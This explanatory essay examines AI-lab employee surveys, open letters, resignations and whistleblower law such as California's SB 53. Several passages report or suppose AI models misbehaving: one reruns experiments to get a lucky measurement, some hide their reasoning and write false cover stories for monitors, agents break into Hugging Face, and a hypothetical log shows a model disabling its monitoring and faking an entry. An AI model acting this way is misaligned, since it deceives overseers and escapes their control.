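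The survey also counted for less in the decision. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees, watched their work and concluded that Mythos Preview wasn't close to being able to replace them. The company conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to others, so it published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model had finished making some code faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Outsiders can learn more from examples like this than from a count of survey answers, although Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

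This change reduces the problem of small samples and leading questions, but staff opinions now influence the decision through one executive's impression of them. An engineer who thinks the model could replace her can't tell whether her view counted, and an outside reviewer has no list of answers to check the executive's impression against.

The Mythos Preview survey followed few of METR's recommendations. It had only two more respondents, and the reported answers were still about a 50 percent chance. But Anthropic published the system card before METR's review came out, and had received METR's first list of objections only on 25 March, so it may have had little time to redesign the survey.

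Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about its later models, with support from other evidence. In June, it judged that its newest model remained well below its human engineers in automated AI research. It said much the same of Claude Fable 5.1, adding that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends and that METR's outside testing supported this conclusion. METR had urged Anthropic to look beyond its survey, and Anthropic has now done so, but this evidence doesn't show whether anyone has rewritten the survey questions.

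## Do open letters and public resignations carry evidence or politics?

Anthropic chose the 16 or 18 people who answered its surveys. Employees who aren't surveyed, or who distrust the people running the survey, can publish an open letter or resign publicly. Many do so only after internal channels have failed them, as they had for most of the Transformer reporter's sources.

An open letter usually combines a warning with a demand, and someone benefits if the demand is met. Hotline reports and panel advice can also serve private interests, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can read an open letter's demand, count its signatures and check what else was happening the week it was published.

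Before anyone has checked the claims in a letter or resignation, a reader can decide how much weight to give it by asking whether it discloses checkable facts or only opinions, what people gave up by signing, what share of the eligible people signed, and who gains if the demand succeeds. The answers don't show whether the warning is true, since neither self-interest nor personal sacrifice determines that.

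### 747 signatures out of 770

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman with little warning and only a vague explanation. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a protest letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out reversed the decision and resigned. They told the board it was "incapable of overseeing" the company (Fortune, 2023). One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

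Altman was back by Tuesday night. Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replaced them, and Fortune (2023) reported that people considered both men friendlier to investors.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune's editor-in-chief called that deal "as good as dead" without Altman in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and that the investors would buy $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, from employees and others. If all $1 billion went to employees, they would receive an average of about $1.3 million each. One employee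 reportedly told Business Insider that other people would make a better chief executive than Altman, but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake (DailyAI, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*).

Employees also had reasons to sign other than money. The board hadn't clearly explained why it fired Altman, and staff complained about this in their letter. They could reasonably fear that the company would fall apart. Even someone who cared only about safety might have preferred a working OpenAI to one whose researchers had all moved to Microsoft. But people who didn't know why the board had acted could hardly judge whether it was right, and their letter gave outsiders no evidence about that.

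Staff also felt pressure to sign. Gizmodo reports that Toner later said employees heard only two options, Altman's return or the destruction of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him. She isn't a neutral witness, since the staff had demanded her resignation. But according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, also reported pressure. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board to replace it. Some of the 747 may have agreed with him and signed anyway, but nobody can tell how many because they all signed the same text.

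Pressure to sign makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of the employees who sincerely opposed the board signed, and so did 90 percent of those who had doubts, because everyone would notice a missing name. If an outsider thought a given employee was equally likely to be in either group, learning that she had signed should raise the estimate that she sincerely opposed the board from 50 percent to only 52 percent. An employee who didn't sign would be ten times as likely to be a doubter as a sincere opponent. Each of the 23 missing names would therefore be much stronger evidence of an employee's views than each of the 747 signatures, which gives doubters another reason to sign.

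### Thirteen people and four principles

Seven months later, in June 2024, a much smaller group asked for the freedom to criticize AI companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

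The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company won't use agreements to forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will let them raise risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
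4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle asks the most of companies. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But they didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed. When a company rejects an employee's report, the two will often disagree about whether the process worked.

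Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the whistleblowers had disclosed very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also pointed out that the agreements the group was protesting might explain the lack of detail.

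The complaint about the agreements was well supported. Gizmodo describes documents leaked to Vox showing that former OpenAI employees could lose their equity, potentially worth millions of dollars, for speaking negatively about the company. The signatures are also evidence. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, although the letter contained no secrets and accused nobody of a specific act. By contrast, nearly the whole company had been willing to tell the board to resign in November 2023.

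It is hard to know how much the letter changed. Before it came out, OpenAI had already opened its Integrity Line in April and, after Vox reported on its exit terms in May, had said it was removing some of the harsher ones. Two years later, OpenAI's policy still lacked the direct route to the board requested in the second principle.

### Letters about military use

Employees have also organized against contracts that would bring their companies money. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the signatories asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same demands. The Decoder counted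 nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* put the numbers at 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google by 28 February. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote separately to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

These letters revealed little about the models, but the joint letter showed employees at each company where some of their counterparts stood. The signatories alleged that the government was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". An engineer at Google who thought everyone at OpenAI wanted the contract could now see 93 people who didn't. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and two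 of its researchers criticized the deal in public, according to WrittenlyHub.

Google staff came closer to raising a risk flag in April. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Google was reportedly close to such a deal. The signatories argued that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge. Google's engineers could examine this practical claim about monitoring and explain how, if at all, the company would learn that a customer had broken its terms.

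Self-interest doesn't explain these letters well. Employees who hold Google or OpenAI shares would probably lose a little if their employer gave up a large customer. Anthropic had more to gain from the letters, because rivals that also refused the terms couldn't replace it.

### The letter that a chief executive signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, but they didn't ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

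Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatures as a share of the people LinkedIn listed at each company. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. By the same headcount, the 93 OpenAI employees who signed the letter on military use were less than 1 percent of the company. The figures are rough, because LinkedIn profiles may be out of date and most of the people counted may never have seen the letter.

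An Anthropic employee risked little with her manager by signing, since Amodei's name was on the list. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from its first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the signatories evidently saw some risk in being named, whether from managers, colleagues, future employers or strangers online.

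The wording was deliberately mild. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, objected to phrases such as "address emerging risks". He argued that a reader might think of hacking while some signatories were thinking of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because it let people with different views sign the same request. As a result, readers can infer less from each signature about what the person believes.

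Leading developers could also gain from what the letter requested. A company that fears losing ground if it slows down alone would benefit from rules that also slow its rivals, and a slower race might help today's leaders stay ahead. A company that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for the same rules, so this possible gain doesn't make the request a bad one. The letter's effect on the companies is unclear. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman said the break-in had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

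### A resignation from outside the safety team

Jacob Coxon signed that letter as an Anthropic employee, and on 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. Mathrubhumi reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, not to test them for danger. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

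Leaving cost him money. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he might benefit if Anthropic did badly, but that interest is weak because he accused OpenAI of the same thing.

Resigning at a large financial loss is much better evidence of sincerity than signing an open letter that everyone else has signed. Suppose that 2 percent of researchers who feared a catastrophe would give up their shares to say so, and 0.1 percent of those who didn't fear one would do the same for attention or some other reason. An outsider who began with even odds that a researcher feared a catastrophe should be about 95 percent confident of it after seeing the researcher make that sacrifice. But the sacrifice can only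 show sincerity, because the researcher would have lost just as much if the fear were mistaken.

Coxon disclosed few new facts. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His most concrete observation was that models now detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work.

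Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believe, which other people could check. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said he was correct. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that many people who build AI hold this fear, though Hubinger's timeframe ends well after Coxon's. A resignation can't show whether the fear is justified.

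### Should anyone have listened to a pre-training researcher?

Coxon was well placed to know how quickly models were improving and how his colleagues talked privately about danger. He had no special skill at estimating the odds of extinction, but nobody has a record of accurate forecasts on that question. A rule that only safety specialists could raise concerns would have silenced him, yet several of those specialists then said in public that he was right.

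Coxon didn't find anything that safety specialists had missed. Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic's safeguards team, had resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", and Hubinger had signed the July letter. Coxon's case is a good reason not to dismiss someone because of his job title, but it is weak evidence that people outside safety teams notice hazards that specialists overlook. A case in which an engineer found a specific flaw in a monitoring system would be a better test.

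An internal channel could have done little with Coxon's complaint. He objected to the race itself and didn't allege a skipped test or a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so there was nothing to investigate. The executives who could take Anthropic out of the race already knew his argument. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports a senator's letter which says that Amodei later told CNN he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". When an employee objects to the company's whole strategy and its leaders have heard the case and carried on, resigning in public may be the only option left.

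### What lawmakers and critics did

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg notes that a very similar resignation post in May 2024 by Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about 1 million. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres during 2026. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence for either side.

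*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, responded within three days by calling for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch". The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections.

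Coxon seems to have drawn attention to existing plans more than he created new ones. Senator Ted Cruz said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Thune said back in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

Coxon also agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to attend. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes one proposal before the council that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties an AI company pays for violations they report. Coxon wouldn't have received any money under it, because he didn't report a violation.

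The critics mostly faulted the warning for its tone or for not being useful. Forlini (2026), Fortune's senior AI reporter, complained that Coxon didn't explain what anyone should do. A remedy would have helped, but a person can see a danger without knowing how to remove it, and demanding a remedy is a common way to keep people quiet. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

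Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei in October to condemn an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. That is a fair question about the company's conduct, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real. It is also in some tension with the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising. Coxon had anticipated that suspicion: he insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and said he no longer gained from a higher valuation.

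### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

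OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic is right about internal use, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

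Mills's sources made more specific claims than Coxon did. If a model wrote a false account of its reasoning during a test, there should be a record that an embedded assessor could look for. But Mills doesn't name the models or publish any documents, so other outsiders can't check the claims. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers the month before. Those three had since warned in an open letter that staff might now be afraid to disagree.

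The word "many" is harder to assess. LinkedIn listed about 16,000 people at the two companies in July, and some of the sources may not work at either. Two dozen people could be reporting what most of their colleagues think, or what their friends on one team think. An anonymous poll of all technical staff, run by an outside organization, could show which is true within a week. Until then, executives can dismiss the report as a faction's view while their critics treat it as the whole company's.

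| Case | What it disclosed | Cost of speaking | Share who took part | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Almost nothing about Altman's conduct | Low; not signing may have cost more | 97% | Altman, investors and staff with shares to sell |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Limits on what staff could say | High enough that all current OpenAI signatories hid their names | 13 people | Future critics, and the public if they are right |
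| Letters on military use, 2026 | Where staff stood, and a gap in monitoring | Possible trouble with managers | Under 1% at OpenAI | Opponents of these uses, and Anthropic |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | How widely staff share a worry | Low where leaders had signed | About 2 to 10%, depending on the company | The public if the risk is real, and perhaps today's leading developers |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | What colleagues believe | His unvested Anthropic shares | One person, with colleagues' support | Supporters of stricter rules |
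| Axios report, 2026 | Claims about model behaviour, without documents | Dismissal, if identified | Unknown | Supporters of slower releases |

### Factions, executives and shareholders

People who distrust open channels worry that organized groups will use those channels to run the company. The worry is reasonable if a set number of objections triggers action. Suppose Anthropic had to review any launch that 100 employees opposed. Fewer than 2 percent of its staff could then force a review of every launch, and a group that had lost an argument over strategy could use safety complaints to reopen it. The group's members might be sincere but also want bigger budgets for their own teams, an interest safety researchers have as much as anyone.

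The 2023 letter is the clearest example of staff taking control of a decision, but they didn't do it through a reporting channel. They could threaten to leave because Microsoft had jobs for them and the head of Salesforce had publicly offered to match their pay. OpenAI could have closed all its hotlines without weakening that threat. The argument about factions is a much stronger objection to giving staff a vote than to letting them flag risks.

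Shutting staff out wouldn't leave the decision with neutral people either. Executives have shares, bonuses and reputations that depend on launches, and investors want a return. OpenAI had given the power to fire its chief executive to a nonprofit board partly for this reason, and employees and investors together defeated that board within five days. Staff and shareholders are often the same people at a company that pays its researchers in shares, though critics of either group's power tend to treat the two as opponents.

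Employees got what they wanted in 2023, when their demand matched the investors' interests, but OpenAI made its Pentagon deal despite the letter against it. These are very few cases, and the 2023 staff also threatened to quit, which is much stronger pressure than a request. But the pattern suggests that employees' shares are more likely to make them hide a danger at their own company than invent one.

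A stake in a competitor can instead give someone a financial incentive to criticize a company. When former OpenAI employees wrote to California's attorney general about the company's plans for its for-profit business, the group behind the letter noted that none of the ex-OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic, as Goldman reported for Fortune. More letters should include a statement like this. Organizers could also disclose how many signatories hold shares in the company or its rivals, without publishing anyone's holdings.

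A company that receives a letter can separate its factual claims from its demands and investigate each claim as carefully as if one person had made it. One witness can be enough to establish a claim, and adding signatures doesn't make it true. Where the number of supporters does matter, a secret ballot run by outsiders would be more informative than a public list. In November 2023, a ballot could have asked separately whether Altman should return, whether the directors should resign and whether their replacements should be independent. Aschenbrenner could have answered all three without anyone noticing that his name was missing from a list. Even in a secret ballot, however, an employee expecting $1 million from the share sale could have voted for the money.

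## What protects an employee who flags a risk?

Jacob Coxon had already resigned when he published his warning, so Anthropic couldn't fire him for it. An employee who wants to keep her job has to ask whether her employer is allowed to punish her for speaking, which depends on what she reports, whom she tells and what her job is. Lawmakers have protected only some employees, so they have also influenced who can safely flag a risk.

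### Who counts in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, gives the most protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or financial loss, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

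A covered employee may report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

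Other employees have to rely on an older California statute, which protects reports that an employer has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 made this statute more useful, because large developers now break the law if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework requires a virus test and the company skips it, any employee may report this to the state, but if the framework doesn't mention the test, most employees have no violation to report. So when a company weakens its framework, most of its staff lose some legal protection as well as grounds for an internal report.

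The danger a covered employee reports must also reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directed it, however much harm it does. Few engineers could say whether a new kind of failure would hurt 40 people or 60, and an engineer who isn't sure may keep quiet.

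The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let any employee tell the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It also counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk". SB 53 instead uses almost the same phrase to limit which employees it covers, and this excludes most of them.

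SB 53 was also broader at first. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Lawmakers removed contractors in a late round of amendments.

### Three people read the same log

Suppose that on 1 March three people at a large developer in San Francisco see in a log that a model switched off the monitoring of its own work and wrote a false entry to hide this. Nobody had set it up as a test. Two of the three are employees, a safety evaluator and a product engineer. The third is a contractor who attacks models to find their faults.

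The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee. If she has reasonable cause to think the behaviour creates a danger of catastrophe, she can report it to the Attorney General immediately, and the company cannot legally punish her for doing so.

The engineer probably isn't covered, so she needs a violation to report. If the episode counts as a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 March the company hasn't broken any rule, so she has nothing to report. After 16 March she can report the company if she has reasonable cause to believe that it missed the deadline. She can't check whether it filed, because the filings are exempt from the state's public records law. The Institute for Law & AI sees a useful side effect, which is that companies have a reason to tell their staff when they have filed, to avoid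 mistaken reports to the state.

During those two weeks, neither statute protects the engineer, even if she tells only her manager that the model is dangerous. Her employer may have promised not to retaliate, but it can change that policy.

The contractor has no protection under either statute unless he can persuade a court that he is really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this argument might work for someone on a long, full-time contract with a single company. The contractor's lack of protection is the hardest to justify, because he looks for dangerous behaviour just as the evaluator does.

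All three would probably be better off in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors. It also protects their relatives, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer. From August 2026, the Directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

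| What each person could safely report | Safety evaluator | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, with SB 53 | A catastrophic danger or a violation of law | A violation of law | Nothing, unless a court treats him as an employee |
| California, if SB 1047 had passed | An unreasonable risk of critical harm, or a breach of the bill's safety duties | The same | The same, because his work concerns the risk |
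| New York | A substantial danger to the public or a violation of law | The same | The same |
| European Union | A breach of EU law | The same | The same |

The European rules protect more people, but someone who sees a new danger still has to connect it to a breach. The log might be evidence of a breach if the AI Act required the company to control that behaviour, but a product engineer is unlikely to know whether the Act required that.

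In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with some support from both parties. Transformer wrote late that year that new federal protection was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. Existing federal protections for people who report financial irregularities might help an employee whose concern can be framed that way. These protections may matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders, since an engineer could argue that the company had misled shareholders about a safeguard.

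### What the protection is worth

Suppose the evaluator reports the log and the company fires her a month later. If she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask for a temporary order, perhaps to get her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant the order, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

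These are strong terms for an employee, because a company usually controls the records that would show why it fired someone. The fine is much weaker, since the state can impose at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes that in about every ten minutes. Any real deterrent has to come from the damages and publicity of a lawsuit, which the employee has to bring.

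SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken. Every quarter, it has to share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests, though other companies have probably met them since.

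SB 53 lets an employee use this channel in good faith but protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who honestly reports a hunch could therefore be identified and then fired, with no claim under SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report, and a company that opens the channel only to covered employees has fewer people to suspect.

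Protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report, so the evaluator could keep her job and the company could still carry on with the model. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### Should protection depend on a person's job?

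The best argument for narrow coverage is that people who work on these risks can judge them, so the state gets better-informed reports. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and Transformer describes executives' fear of giving staff "carte blanche" to release them under the guise of whistleblowing. When Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047, it criticized the bill's whistleblower provisions in its letter of support. It openly supported SB 53.

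Fear of leaks is a good reason to limit whom employees may tell, but a weaker reason to limit which employees may report. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing them to other agencies. Lawmakers could apply the same rules to a product engineer's report. Fear of leaks was a stronger objection to SB 1047, which allowed the state to publish a complaint after removing confidential information.

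Companies could also object that broad protection makes it hard to dismiss anyone, since employees who expect to lose their jobs could report a danger first. But California already puts the same burden of proof on employers when any employee reports a violation of law, so extending it to reports of danger would add to a problem employers already have. The reasonable-cause test also screens out some opportunists. Wider coverage would bring the Attorney General more weak reports, and his office would need technical staff to sort them.

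The argument for broad coverage is that the person who sees the danger may not have a job title that narrower rules cover. In AI this applies especially to contractors, who often outnumber employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Institute for Law & AI says developers frequently use them to run safety evaluations and to attack models to find faults. SB 53 leaves out many of these specialists, so even someone who thinks only specialists should raise the alarm has reason to object to it.

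It is not yet clear exactly whom the law covers. "Covered employee" could be read broadly to include anyone in information security, since they help to prevent the theft of model weights, or narrowly to include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report a risk.

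Companies could settle some of this doubt now by writing to each employee they consider covered. SB 53 requires them to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each person once a year. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this as a duty to all employees, although the law's text mentions only covered ones. A letter would tell an employee that she is considered covered before she has anything to report, while a displayed notice could leave her unsure whether it applies to her.

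From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. It should give some idea of how many specialists use the law, but it won't show what product engineers or contractors saw but didn't report.

### Agreements that outlasted the job

A company can also discourage criticism without firing anyone. Until 2024, OpenAI's paperwork for new employees required them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose equity they had already earned. Many were paid more in equity than in salary, and they could sell it only when the company arranged a sale. Staff gave this small clause little thought when they joined, but by the time they left, they had a great deal to lose by refusing to sign. If they did sign, they could still lose their equity for criticizing the company.

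In July, two months after OpenAI began dropping the harsher terms, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer questions how much of that policy was public relations.

SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities. It doesn't forbid a contract that only prevents them from criticizing the company in public. Meta has used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. At an event in London in late 2025, she pointed to her fellow speaker to answer whenever Facebook came up. An AI researcher under a similar clause could write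 to the Attorney General but might not be able to discuss her concern in public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) describes their jobs in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and the three say that she coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter used.

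When OpenAI fired the safety researchers, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October they replied with a four-page letter, which they also posted on X. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor what its models do, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

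They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors, though on narrower terms than at Anthropic.

Each of the three described a different conversation about why they were fired. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that he "was told verbally" he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as suggesting he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before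 sharing it.

Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and that the IT department never removed her access, although she asked it to when she no longer needed it. If so, her access was legitimate at first, but her account as reported doesn't establish whether she read any of the email after she stopped needing it.

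OpenAI responded on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

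OpenAI hasn't disclosed which rules the three broke, what information was involved or who received it. It told Fortune about a pattern of misconduct but didn't connect it to METR, the only reason Korbak says he heard for the firings. Its statement to NPR implies that at least some of the mishandling involved an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the firings. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as employee privacy, information security or a possible lawsuit. But Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, so privacy wouldn't prevent it from telling them.

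### Would the law have helped them?

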